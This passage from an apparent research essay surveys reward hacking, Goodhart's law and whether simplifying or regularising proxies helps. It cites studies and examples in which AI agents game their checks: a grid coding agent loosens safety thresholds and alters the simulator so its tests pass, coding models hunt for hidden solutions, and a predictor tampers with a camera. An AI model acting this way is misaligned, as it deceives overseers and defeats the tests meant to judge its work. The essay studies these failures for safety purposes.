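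A designer has slightly more options when the set of policies is finite, because some informative proxy that never reverses the true ranking always exists, although a simplification in the strict sense may not. Skalse and colleagues give a small example with four deterministic policies, for which 12 rankings are possible. In each ranking, a designer can treat only two of the six pairs of policies as equal, but not both at once.

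They call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts any reversal, even between policies that training would never reach. An agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change, so it matters little that the proxy would undervalue a solution.

Laidlaw and colleagues count only policies that do worse than the reference policy as hacking, which makes hacking easier to rule out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method for correcting a proxy rules out hacking in that sense. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, which means regularising the optimiser.

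### How many bits does a safe proxy need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brings them about.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It earns reward for reducing outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who thought of these two tricks could forbid them, but there are too many others to list in advance.

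Marklund and colleagues assume that ignorant behaviour is mostly harmless. An untrained robot just falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, a share $s$ of outcomes is safe, and the agent can reach any particular outcome with probability $p$. For the agent to end up with a safe outcome with probability $v$, the proxy must contain at least

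$$\frac{1}{p}\left(v\log_2\frac{v}{s} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-s}\right)$$

bits of information about the true objective.

If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and $v$ is 0.99, the expression in brackets is about 10 bits, roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome. But the designer does not know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each outcome has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being reachable, the proxy has to rank about a billion safe outcomes above the unsafe ones, which takes about 10 billion bits in total. A choice between two responses provides at most one bit, so even the 15 million comparisons used to train WorldPM would provide at most 15 million bits.

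A penalty on the proxy can remove noise, but it cannot add information about the true objective that was missing from the data used to build the proxy.

The size of the bound depends heavily on the assumptions. Making safe outcomes ten times rarer adds only about 3 bits to the expression in brackets, but making each outcome ten times harder to reach multiplies the total by ten. Besides comparisons, pretraining on an enormous amount of text also gives a language model information about what people want, which counts towards the total if the proxy uses it.

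The most questionable assumption is that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Knowing that one blackout is bad would then not help us judge the next. Regularisation relies on similar cases usually having similar values, so this version of the theorem excludes the situation in which a simple proxy would work.

Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by dividing outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. The relevant quantity is then how often the agent can reach at least one member of a group. They argue that this may be no easier than reaching a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to become reachable together.

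That need not be true. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, and the agent can reach each with probability one in 1,000, independently of the others. It can then reach at least one 63 per cent of the time, and the factor $1/p$ falls from 1,000 to 1.6. A broad category such as "the grid stays on and nobody gets hurt" is probably reachable far more often than any exact sequence of events within it. If people's values follow such broad categories, a safe proxy could need far fewer bits.

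The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then finds the best possible plan. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent ask questions and receive feedback as it acts, much like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's regular updates.

Their most hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law, is that however few bits the designer can provide, some proxy with no more than that many bits beats the best uninformed behaviour, provided the agent optimises weakly enough. The agent maximises $\lambda$ times the proxy reward minus its KL divergence from a baseline, so $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the usual KL penalty. The law requires only that some policies that look equally good beforehand turn out to differ in true value.

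Like Hoerl and Kennard's theorem about ridge regression, Goldilocks' law shows that a good setting exists without showing how to find it. It also doesn't show that any particular crude proxy will help, since the law lets the designer choose the proxy as well as $\lambda$.

### Hand-written rules

A hand-written rule is about as simple as a proxy can be. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero, an early version of the reasoning model, with rules alone. An accuracy reward checked whether the final answer was right, a format reward checked the layout, and the two had equal weight. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning.

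This supports using simple proxies where a simple rule captures most of what people want, as in mathematics. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DeepSeek-R1's final training stage added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, show what can happen when a simple rule measures the wrong things. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal questions and rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. They used GRPO with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02.

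On 320 yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 50 to 7.2 per cent, mostly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90 to 10.9 per cent. The model was right on 66 per cent of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, compared with 56 per cent of those it answered before training, but 35 answers are too few to show whether its legal reasoning changed.

The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. The rule kept rewarding extra length up to about 308 words, more than 256 tokens can hold. Responses therefore grew until they reached the limit, leaving no room for the answer. This closely resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, with tokens as the limited resource and the answer as the omitted attribute. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid giving a definite answer.

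They built this rule to be a bad proxy, so we can't learn much from the experiment about how often sensible rules fail. But it shows that neither a simple proxy nor a KL penalty of that strength was enough to prevent a collapse.

Software tests are a better rule, because a program normally has to work to pass them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects and ran each model three times per task. The environment had no internet access, and Gui had removed later versions of the code, which would have contained the solutions.

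Nearly every model still tried to find the finished solution instead of working it out. Models usually began by trying to solve the problem, then searched the project's history when they got stuck. Some went on to search its raw storage and the rest of the machine. These attempts were rare on easy problems and most common on the hardest ones.

Gui believes the models learned this shortcut in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. That is plausible, but Gui observed the finished models and not their training. The study may also count some honest work as cheating, such as looking through installed packages to fix a problem with how software is built.

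The tests in this example may measure with perfect accuracy whether the code works, but they don't measure how the agent obtained it, which matters if the designer wants a model that can solve new problems. Simplifying the tests would not help. The designer has to remove the answers from the environment or penalise the agent for searching for them.

### When the simplest fit copies the rater

According to the reply to the LessWrong proposal, the simplest pattern in the data may be a bad one. For example, "looks good to the rater" might fit the labels better than "is good".

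Suppose that raters judge 10,000 responses and persuasive falsehoods fool them in 100 cases. A rule that tracks the truth gets those 100 labels wrong, and it takes about 800 bits to list which ones they are. A designer who picks the shortest full description of the labels will therefore choose a rule that predicts the raters exactly, unless that rule takes at least 800 bits more to describe than the rule that tracks the truth. With a million labels and the same error rate, the threshold rises to about 80,000 bits, so collecting more data of the same kind favours the wrong rule.

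*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses a more extreme version, in which an AI system guards a diamond and can predict what a security camera will show. Some of the system's plans would let a thief replace the diamond or tamper with the camera so that the video looks fine. The system's predictor must represent the tampering internally to predict the video correctly. The designers therefore train a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions about what is really happening.

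The reporter can be trained only on cases that people understand. An honest reporter, called a direct translator, converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. A human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so training cannot distinguish them by accuracy on those cases. If the training data contains human mistakes, the human simulator fits it better.

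A regulariser might solve this problem by penalising the human simulator more heavily. Christiano and colleagues tried several penalties and looked for a counterexample to each. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* later reviewed 197 proposals from a public contest, many of which were also regularisers. The table lists four of these ideas.

| What the penalty discourages | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
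|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Translating a few concepts may be simpler than modelling a whole person | Translation becomes more complex as the predictor grows, but the model of the person does not |
| Computation | The translator can reuse the predictor's own conclusions | The training questions may be easy to answer by simulating a person |
| Abrupt changes in answers | A simulator's answer flips when tampering becomes just too quick for the camera to catch | The predictor may represent very different situations in almost the same way, so honest answers can change abruptly too |
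| Keeping much of the predictor's information | Compression might remove what a simulator needs | The compression step could itself simulate a person and keep only that person's beliefs |

Three of these penalties match meanings of "simpler" that reward-model designers also use: complexity, smoothness and information retained. The counterexample to complexity is the most troubling for the proposal, because the problem it shows gets worse as AI systems become more capable. The gap between a person's understanding of the world and the predictor's can keep growing, since the person's stays about the same size.

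These failures are possible, but nobody has measured them. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case and reject any method that could fail in it. They think a penalty on computation may still work with a well-chosen dataset, but leave the question open. When the predictor is small, or when its concepts are close to human ones, the direct translator may well be simpler.

In ordinary reward models, too, a complexity penalty helps more with scattered mistakes than with a simple bias that the raters share, because fitting scattered mistakes takes a more complex model.

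### Telling values from mistakes

To correct for raters' mistakes, a designer needs to know which choices were mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the designer cannot work this out from behaviour alone, even by favouring simple explanations.

They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$. The table gives several explanations for a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit, all of which predict the same behaviour.

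| Explanation | What the smoker wants | How the smoker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Mainly health, with some pleasure from smoking | Fairly well, but with weak self-control |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By a fixed script, whatever the goal |
| Fully rational | To do exactly what the smoker does | Always takes the most wanted action |
| Fully irrational | To avoid everything the smoker does | Always takes the least wanted action |
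| Reversed | The opposite of the plausible wants | Acts on the opposite of those wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The indifferent, fully rational and fully irrational explanations add only a few instructions to that description, so they are close to the simplest possible. The reversed explanation adds only two minus signs to the plausible one, so it is about as simple.

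They prove these results for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue, without a full proof, that the plausible explanation is much more complex than the simplest ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Favouring simpler explanations would fail even if this argument were wrong, because it could not separate the plausible explanation from its opposite.

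More observations would not solve the problem, because the proofs already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Yet people can judge each other's values, and they often reach similar conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make. A designer would have to build in similar assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative.

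The usual loss for standard reward models assumes that raters choose the better response with some random error. If two answers are equally good but raters pick the longer one 60 per cent of the time, the reward model learns that the extra length is worth $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. Another model could give length no value and attribute a bias of 0.41 to the raters. Both models predict the same choices, so these comparisons cannot show which is right. A penalty on large weights could favour either one, depending on whether it applies to the value of length, the raters' bias or both.

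In practice, regularisers are much narrower than a preference for short programs, and training a standard reward model excludes most of the strange explanations in the table. But it excludes them because the designer has already assumed how raters choose, and that assumption can be wrong.

### Estimation error and the rest

A defender of regularisation can accept all of this, because the claim that it reduces overfitting never depended on the proxy being complete. Let $r_\infty$ be the reward that the designer's method would learn from unlimited data of the same kind. The error in the fitted proxy $\hat r$ then has two parts:

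$$\hat r - r \;=\; \underbrace{(\hat r - r_\infty)}_{\text{estimation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(r_\infty - r)}_{\text{misspecification}}$$

Regularisation can reduce estimation error, but correcting a misspecified proxy requires better data or additional terms in the proxy. For example, Sahoo and Shenk recommend adding a reward for correct or properly formatted answers. Raters who check facts before judging would give better labels than raters who rely on first impressions.

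This is a good answer to the charge that regularisation is useless, but accepting it means giving up the idea that simplifying a proxy is enough by itself. Simplifying the proxy can also conflict with adding new terms to it, because a uniform penalty tends to shrink a new term supported by few examples unless the designer penalises that term less.

Finding the missing term is often the hardest part. In the legal experiment, anyone who read the responses would have noticed that the answers were missing. A bias shared by the raters and the people who test the finished model is much harder to notice, because the model would also do well in their tests.

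## Does simplifying help when people game the measure?

Once people learn what raises a proxy such as a credit score, exam mark or search ranking, some change their behaviour to improve theirs, which is called adversarial Goodhart. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a press report about a lender that judged applicants by how they used their phones. A fraudster reportedly used 30 SIM cards to work out the lender's algorithm, then took \$30,000 in one day.

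A lender can only change the score, since it can't put a KL penalty on its applicants the way a developer can on a language model.

Suppose that a trait $y$, such as creditworthiness, has mean 0 and variance 1, and that an input $x$ measures it exactly until people start gaming. The designer scores each person at $bx$. People then shift $x$ by $b \cdot g$, where $g$ is their ability to game. They shift it further when $b$ is larger because they have more to gain. Gaming ability is independent of the trait, with mean 0 and variance 1. (If the average were above zero, the designer could subtract the average gain from everyone's score.) The expected squared error is

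$$\mathbb{E}\big[(b(y + bg) - y)^2\big] = (1-b)^2 + b^4$$

The first term is the cost of giving $x$ too little weight, and the second is the noise that gaming adds.

| How the designer chooses the weight | $b$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the input | 0 | 1 |
| Fit the data collected before anyone gamed | 1 | 1 |
| Refit to new data until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

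The best fit to the old data does no better than ignoring $x$. Ordinary regularisation would not help, because designers tune the penalty on held-out data from the same source. In those data $x$ predicts $y$ perfectly, so the best penalty is zero at any sample size. A ridge penalty would have to be about 0.7 times the sample size to reduce $b$ to 0.59, so it would have to grow as data accumulate, even though overfitting becomes less of a problem.

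Refitting helps more. With $b = 1$, gaming doubles the variance of $x$, and the best fit to the new data is 0.5. At that weight people game less, so the next refit gives 0.8, and the weight eventually settles at 0.68. This weight is the best fit to the data it produces, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit. Lowering it also weakens the incentive to game, which makes $x$ more informative, so the designer gains by going slightly below 0.68.

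A designer at 0.59 will be tempted to go back up to 0.74, which is now the best fit to the data. Switching would raise the error from 0.29 to 0.37 because people would react. If nobody reacted, it would reduce the error to 0.26.

This is good support for the bolder reading of the LessWrong proposal, though not for the usual reason. A smaller $b$ restrains people who optimise against the score, much as a stronger KL penalty restrains a policy.

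### When a lower weight is better

The example comes from Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). They describe their argument as "orthogonal to concerns about model overfitting". Their general model also allows gaming ability to correlate with the trait. It assumes that the score is linear and that people shift the measure in proportion to its weight. They prove that there is a single best weight, which is positive and lower than any positive weight at which refitting could settle. Refitting to the data produced under the best weight always gives a higher weight.

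When gaming ability and the trait are uncorrelated, the best weight is at least 79 per cent of the weight at which refitting settles. A designer who can refit safely therefore gets most of the reduction by refitting. But refitting doesn't always settle. If the standard deviation of $g$ is 3 instead of 1, the weight eventually alternates between about 0.13 and 0.87, with errors of 0.76 and 5.2 respectively. Fixing the weight at one third gives an error of 0.56.

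The theorem allows the best weight to be above the one that best fits the old data. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who pay for fake reviews may also tend to sell worse products. Fake reviews would then raise the ratings of bad products most and narrow the gap between good and bad ones, so the designer may need a larger weight to widen it again. With a correlation of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for $g$, the best weight is 1.14, which is above the 1 that fits the old data but below the 1.20 at which refitting settles.

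The advice can also reverse if the designer values the ability to game. A college might care how well applicants prepare for tests, because the same skill will help them in their courses. Suppose the college wants to predict a weighted average of the trait and gaming ability, and the other numbers are the same as in the first example. The best weight is then above the refitted one if gaming ability counts for more than 38 per cent of the average.

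The designer also needs enough market power to keep to the lower weight. A large search engine can respond less to features that websites manipulate. A bank with many competitors would lose business if it used credit data less than they do, so Frankel and Kartik suggest that governments might have to intervene.

### If everyone games equally

Charles Goodhart himself has studied regularisation. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) compares ridge regression with lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and can set some to exactly zero. The paper assumes that everyone faces the same known cost of faking each input.

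Suppose the effort needed to fake an input rises with the square of the shift, at the same rate $c$ for every input. Each person then shifts an input with weight $w_j$ by $w_j/c$, which raises the score by $\sum_j w_j^2/c$. With weights of 2 and 1 and $c = 5$, everyone gains one point. Ridge regression is equivalent to capping the sum of squared weights, so halving the cap from 5 to 2.5 would halve the gain from gaming.

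Hennessy and Goodhart prove a matching result for lasso only in the limit where the cost of faking becomes extremely steep. In that limit, faking an input by up to one unit costs almost nothing, and faking it by more costs too much to be worthwhile. Everyone therefore shifts every input in the score by one unit, and the gain is the sum of the absolute weights.

So both penalties reduce the bias from gaming, but the designer doesn't need them for this. Everyone in the example gains one point, so subtracting one point from every score removes the bias without changing the weights.

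If costs depend on the percentage by which people inflate an input, the designer does have to lower the weights. With $c = 1$ and an original weight of 1, the weight should fall to 0.618. Everyone then inflates the input by 61.8 per cent, and $0.618 \times 1.618 = 1$, so each score is what it would have been without gaming. Lowering the weight loses no information because it undoes a known inflation.

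Shrinkage improves accuracy in Frankel and Kartik's model because people differ in their ability to game and the designer can't tell who has gamed more. When everyone games equally, a heavier penalty helps only by reducing the effort people spend on gaming that gains them nothing. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a planner who counts this waste would choose a larger ridge penalty than a statistician who cares only about accuracy.

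### Which inputs to shrink

Real scores combine inputs that differ in how easily people can fake them. Suppose that $y$ is the sum of two independent inputs, each with variance 1. People can game the first as in the opening example but can't fake the second. The best weights are 0.59 and 1, with an error of 0.29. Ridge regression shrinks both weights equally, and its best weight is 0.68 on each, with an error of 0.42. Some of that error comes from shrinking the weight on the input that people can't fake.

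Lasso can do worse. If the honest input's true weight is 0.5 instead of 1, a lasso penalty that lowers the first weight from 1 to 0.5 removes the honest input. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulated a similar case and concluded that lasso "does exactly the wrong thing". They found that the best rule resembles ridge regression when every input is equally hard to fake.

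Using fewer inputs can also make a score easier to game. Suppose that ten inputs each measure the trait exactly, and that people have to fake each one separately. If the score puts a weight of 1 on a single input, gaming adds an error of 1. If it puts 0.1 on each of the ten, people have a tenth of the incentive to fake any one of them, and the total error is 0.01. The ridge penalty is smaller for the evenly spread weights, while the lasso penalty is the same for both scores. Hennessy and Goodhart similarly find that averaging two models with the same sum of squared weights but no inputs in common halves the loss from gaming. These benefits are smaller if one trick can shift several inputs at once.

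A designer could instead drop every input that is easy to fake. Björkegren and colleagues tested this in simulations and found that it made scores harder to game but sometimes less accurate. In their phone data, average battery level was easy to manipulate but also among the best predictors of a person's characteristics.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested a manipulation-robust score on people with real money at stake, whereas much of the earlier evidence came from theory and simulation. For example, *Strategic Classification* (2015) used 7,076 tips from a Brazilian recommendation site, half of them spam, and calculated that a standard classifier would do very poorly if spammers gamed it as the theory assumes.

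Researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how each person used the phone. In some weeks the participants had no reason to change their behaviour. In others, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. From the responses, the researchers estimated how hard each behaviour was to change. They then built a lasso score from the ungamed data, and a robust score that also allowed for the gaming it would cause. Each score could use at most three inputs.

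In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned the type of score and whether participants could see its formula.

The robust method shrank some weights more than others. The number of texts sent was about 14 times easier to manipulate than the number of calls made. In the income score, the robust method cut the weight on texts sent by 73 per cent and the weight on calls made by 13 per cent. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to fake.

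The table gives the typical error in dollars across all the characteristics the app estimated. It compares the payments people received with those they would have received if the app had used the true values.

| Condition | Lasso | Robust score |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to game | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Incentive, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Incentive, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Researchers' forecast for a disclosed formula | 7.78 | 4.02 |

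The robust score was slightly worse on ungamed data but clearly better once people knew the formula, with a p-value of 0.021 for the difference. For the income score alone, the errors were \$3.68 and \$3.48, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Disclosing the formula raised the error by 23 per cent for lasso, while disclosing it and switching to the robust score would have raised it by only 9 per cent.

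The experiment supports shrinking the weights on inputs according to how easily people can fake them. It is weaker evidence about how much damage gaming does, because lasso's error rose far less than the researchers had forecast. The phone data were also poor predictors, explaining only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence, so even before gaming began, paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate as using either score.

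### Estimating the cost of faking

To shrink each input's weight by the right amount, a designer needs to know what that input costs to fake, and historical data on ungamed behaviour don't show this. Randomised payments can reveal it, but they are expensive. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) tried using survey estimates instead, asking 171 people, including researchers and online workers, how Kenyans would respond to payments for various phone behaviours. The correlation between these guesses and the costs estimated by experiment was only 0.30.

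Even so, the guesses helped with one of the two scores tested. In simulations with a disclosed formula, the expected error of the income score was \$3.88 with lasso, \$3.64 with the guessed costs and \$3.59 with the measured costs. For the intelligence score, the guessed costs gave no improvement over lasso, and even the measured costs made almost no difference.

Designers also have to predict how people will respond to these costs. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) describes the standard model, in which each person weighs the benefit of a better result against the cost of faking it. The Kenyan participants followed this model only loosely. When they could see the formula, 75 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction, but only 17 per cent were both in that direction and statistically significant. When the formula was secret, most were in the wrong direction.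 A designer who assumes perfectly rational gaming may therefore shrink some inputs too much.

Using a score can also change the cost of gaming it. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) point out that most work on strategic classification treats this cost as fixed, although in practice earlier decisions affect it. For example, a widely used credit score can create a market for services that help people raise it. A designer who set the penalties when faking was expensive would then have to measure the costs again and shrink the weights on the affected inputs further.

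## How much regularisation is enough, and how can one tell?

Someone fitting a curve can choose the penalty by trying several values of $\lambda$, measuring each fit's error on data they held back, and keeping the fit with the lowest error. This works because the error on held-back data estimates the error on new points, which is what they care about.

Held-out comparisons for a reward model resemble its training data rather than the responses of an optimised policy, so they do not measure what the designer cares about.

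Suppose that proxy scores and true quality are jointly normal across the starting policy's responses, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.8. The exception is one response in 1,000, which is a hack that scores 5 on the proxy but has a true quality of −2. The table shows the results of best-of-$n$ sampling.

| Responses sampled, $n$ | Average proxy score | Average true value | Share of hacks chosen |
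|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.75 | 1.63 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 4.35 | −0.31 | 63% |

The best $n$ is about 80. Without the hacks, the true value would keep rising, reaching 2.6 at $n = 1{,}000$. One can hardly distinguish these two cases with held-out data, because only about 20 in 10,000 random comparisons include a hack. The hacks lower the proxy's accuracy from 79.5 to 79.4 per cent, a drop smaller than the sampling error of about 0.4 points on 10,000 comparisons.

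The hacks also lower the correlation under the reference policy only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78. Measuring it again after optimisation can mislead in the other direction, because even without hacks the correlation is only 0.38 among the top-scoring 1% of responses. This is an example of what Majka and El-Mhamdi call the benign form of Goodhart's law.

### Does held-out accuracy predict the result?

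Gao and colleagues provide only weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust. They compared gold scores under best-of-1,000 sampling, and their proxies all learned from the same source of labels, so the pattern may not extend to other reward models. Even a perfect relationship would only help a designer choose between reward models, not decide how far to optimise against the chosen one.

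Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested the relationship more directly in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* by training ten reward models on the same comparisons, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model in turn served as the gold model for the other nine. They compared each proxy's accuracy with how much of the possible improvement its policy achieved. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO, and policies trained on similarly accurate proxies could perform very differently. These proxies differed only in random label errors, and accuracy is probably a worse guide when a proxy has a systematic bias.

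Testing the proxies on the starting model's own responses raised the correlation slightly for PPO, to 0.65, but lowered it to 0.64 for best-of-$n$. The quality of the test responses mattered more. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the better response in each pair ranked near the top, presumably because PPO pushes the policy further towards such responses. Collecting more responses per prompt also improved the predictions without a larger labelling budget.

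The policy's own responses mattered more in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The experiments used five reward models, each trained on a different mixture of responses from the starting policy and from other models. A reward model trained on none of the policy's own responses was 76.2 per cent accurate on other models' responses but only 58.7 per cent accurate on the policy's. One trained only on the policy's own responses was 63.0 per cent accurate on other models' responses and 66.0 per cent accurate on the policy's. Reward models that did well on other models' responses and badly on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking. The two studies may disagree because flipping labels at random makes a reward model worse on all responses, whereas changing the mixture makes it better on some and worse on others.

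Even responses sampled from the starting policy become less representative of the policy's output as training proceeds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that, because of this shift, standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model in stages, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. This needs no new labels, but it does need such comparisons to exist, and they can be rare. If a policy now produces only responses that would once have ranked in the top 1%, about one in 10,000 random pairs of old responses has both in that range.

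### Judging the current policy's responses

The most direct check is to label the current policy's outputs. In the example with hacks, labelling 100 outputs from best-of-1,000 would reveal about 63 hacks. Smaller problems take far more labels to detect. A designer needs about 2,200 comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that a policy's win rate has fallen from 50 to 47 per cent.

The designer needs many more comparisons when also choosing a penalty. Miao and colleagues picked the coefficient of their KL penalty by hand from eight values between 0.0001 and 1. Testing eight values at ten points in training, with 2,200 comparisons each, would take 176,000 comparisons. Choosing the best of the 80 policies would also bring back the optimiser's curse. If all 80 were equally good, the highest measured win rate would be about 2.6 points too high, so the designer would need fresh labels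 to estimate the chosen policy's win rate.

Repeated checks seem to help. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) finds that frequent audits reduce proxy reward that the gold reward does not support, which it treats as a kind of economic rent. It also cites earlier work in which repeated rounds of RLHF reduced overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

A stronger language model can stand in for human labellers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies policies trained against a judge that scores responses against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different model family grades the same responses, and the researchers check whether this gold score diverges from the training judge's proxy score. A fixed bias in either judge, such as consistently generous marking, cannot cause the gold score to fall while the proxy score rises. But if both judges overvalue flattery,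 a policy that learns to flatter will raise both scores and no gap will appear. Human labels can fail in the same way, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the two curves developers usually watch, reward and KL divergence, don't show when quality has begun to fall. The reward keeps rising and the divergence stays within its limit. According to the paper, developers often skip the separate evaluation that would reveal the problem, or run it only at the end.

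*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping training when scores on such evaluations fall twice in a row, and keeping the best saved version. The paper tests this rule in a simulation of a shared computing platform with both hacking and healthy training runs.

| Stopping rule | Hacking runs caught | Healthy runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row in the outside score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
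| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| A fixed point in training | 100% | 64.5% |

Training loss was a poor signal because it levelled off at about the same point in hacking and healthy runs. The figures for the outside score are probably optimistic because Zhang and colleagues assumed that it tracks true quality when they programmed the hacking runs to peak and then decline on it. The rule also responds late. With an evaluation after every 15 per cent of training, a run that peaks at 60 per cent continues to 90 per cent. The designer still gets the version from the peak, but the run has already used most of the computing time.

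### Early stopping with a guarantee

A designer who knows a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true objective can also decide when to stop training without an outside score. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule of this kind from geometry.

A policy can be represented by its occupancy measure, which is how often it takes each action in each situation. Each policy is then a point, and the possible policies together fill a region with flat sides. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's average reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. The angle $\theta$ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree. When the angle is zero, they rank all policies in the same order.

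Steepest-ascent training first moves the policy straight along the proxy's direction. If the angle $\theta$ between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a boundary of the feasible region, it has to move along that boundary, and each new boundary turns the path further from the proxy's direction.

Suppose that the path has turned 70° away from the proxy's direction, and that $\theta$ is at most 30°. The true reward's direction could then be anywhere from 40° to 100° away from the path. Up to 90°, further training still raises the true reward, but beyond 90° it lowers it. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop as soon as the angle could exceed 90°. In terms of quantities that a designer can in principle measure, the rule is to stop when

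$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} \;<\; \sin\theta\;\|R_{\text{proxy}}\|$$

The left side is the gain in average proxy reward per unit of distance moved, where $\eta_i$ is the occupancy measure of policy $\pi_i$. The length $\|R_{\text{proxy}}\|$, which excludes any part of the reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies, is the maximum gain per unit, reached by moving straight along the proxy's direction. Training stops when the gain per unit falls to 17 per cent of that maximum for $\theta = 10°$, 50 per cent for $\theta = 30°$, and 87 per cent for $\theta = 60°$.

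The same angle can set the strength of a penalty. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a policy has the best worst-case reward if it maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty on the part of its occupancy measure perpendicular to the proxy's direction. If the proxy's length is 1, the penalty's coefficient is $\tan\theta$, which is 0.18 for an angle of 10°, 1 for 45° and 5.7 for 80°.

Tests of the stopping rule covered 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards in small simulated environments, such as grids and decision trees. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. The rule prevented all of these falls, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it has to stop when any true reward within the angle could start to fall, even though most others would still be rising.

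Karwowski and colleagues built both reward functions in these tests, so they could calculate the angle. A designer has to estimate it, for example from expert judgements of the true reward. An estimate that is too high only makes training stop sooner than necessary, but one that is too low can lead to a result as bad as with no stopping rule. The distances are also hard to measure in large systems. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the occupancy measure is a probability for every possible response, and samples give only a noisy estimate of it.

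### Setting the strength from the proxy's reliability

One can also use a bound on the proxy's average error to decide how hard to optimise. Such a bound is particularly easy to use with a quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution.

Suppose that true values and proxy scores both lie between 0 and 1, that the proxy scores are evenly spread, and that the proxy is wrong by at most $k$ on average across the trusted distribution. The top fraction $q$ has an average proxy score of $1 - q/2$. The bound on a quantiliser's harm also applies to its error, which is at most $k/q$ on average. Its average true value is therefore at least

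$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{k}{q}$$

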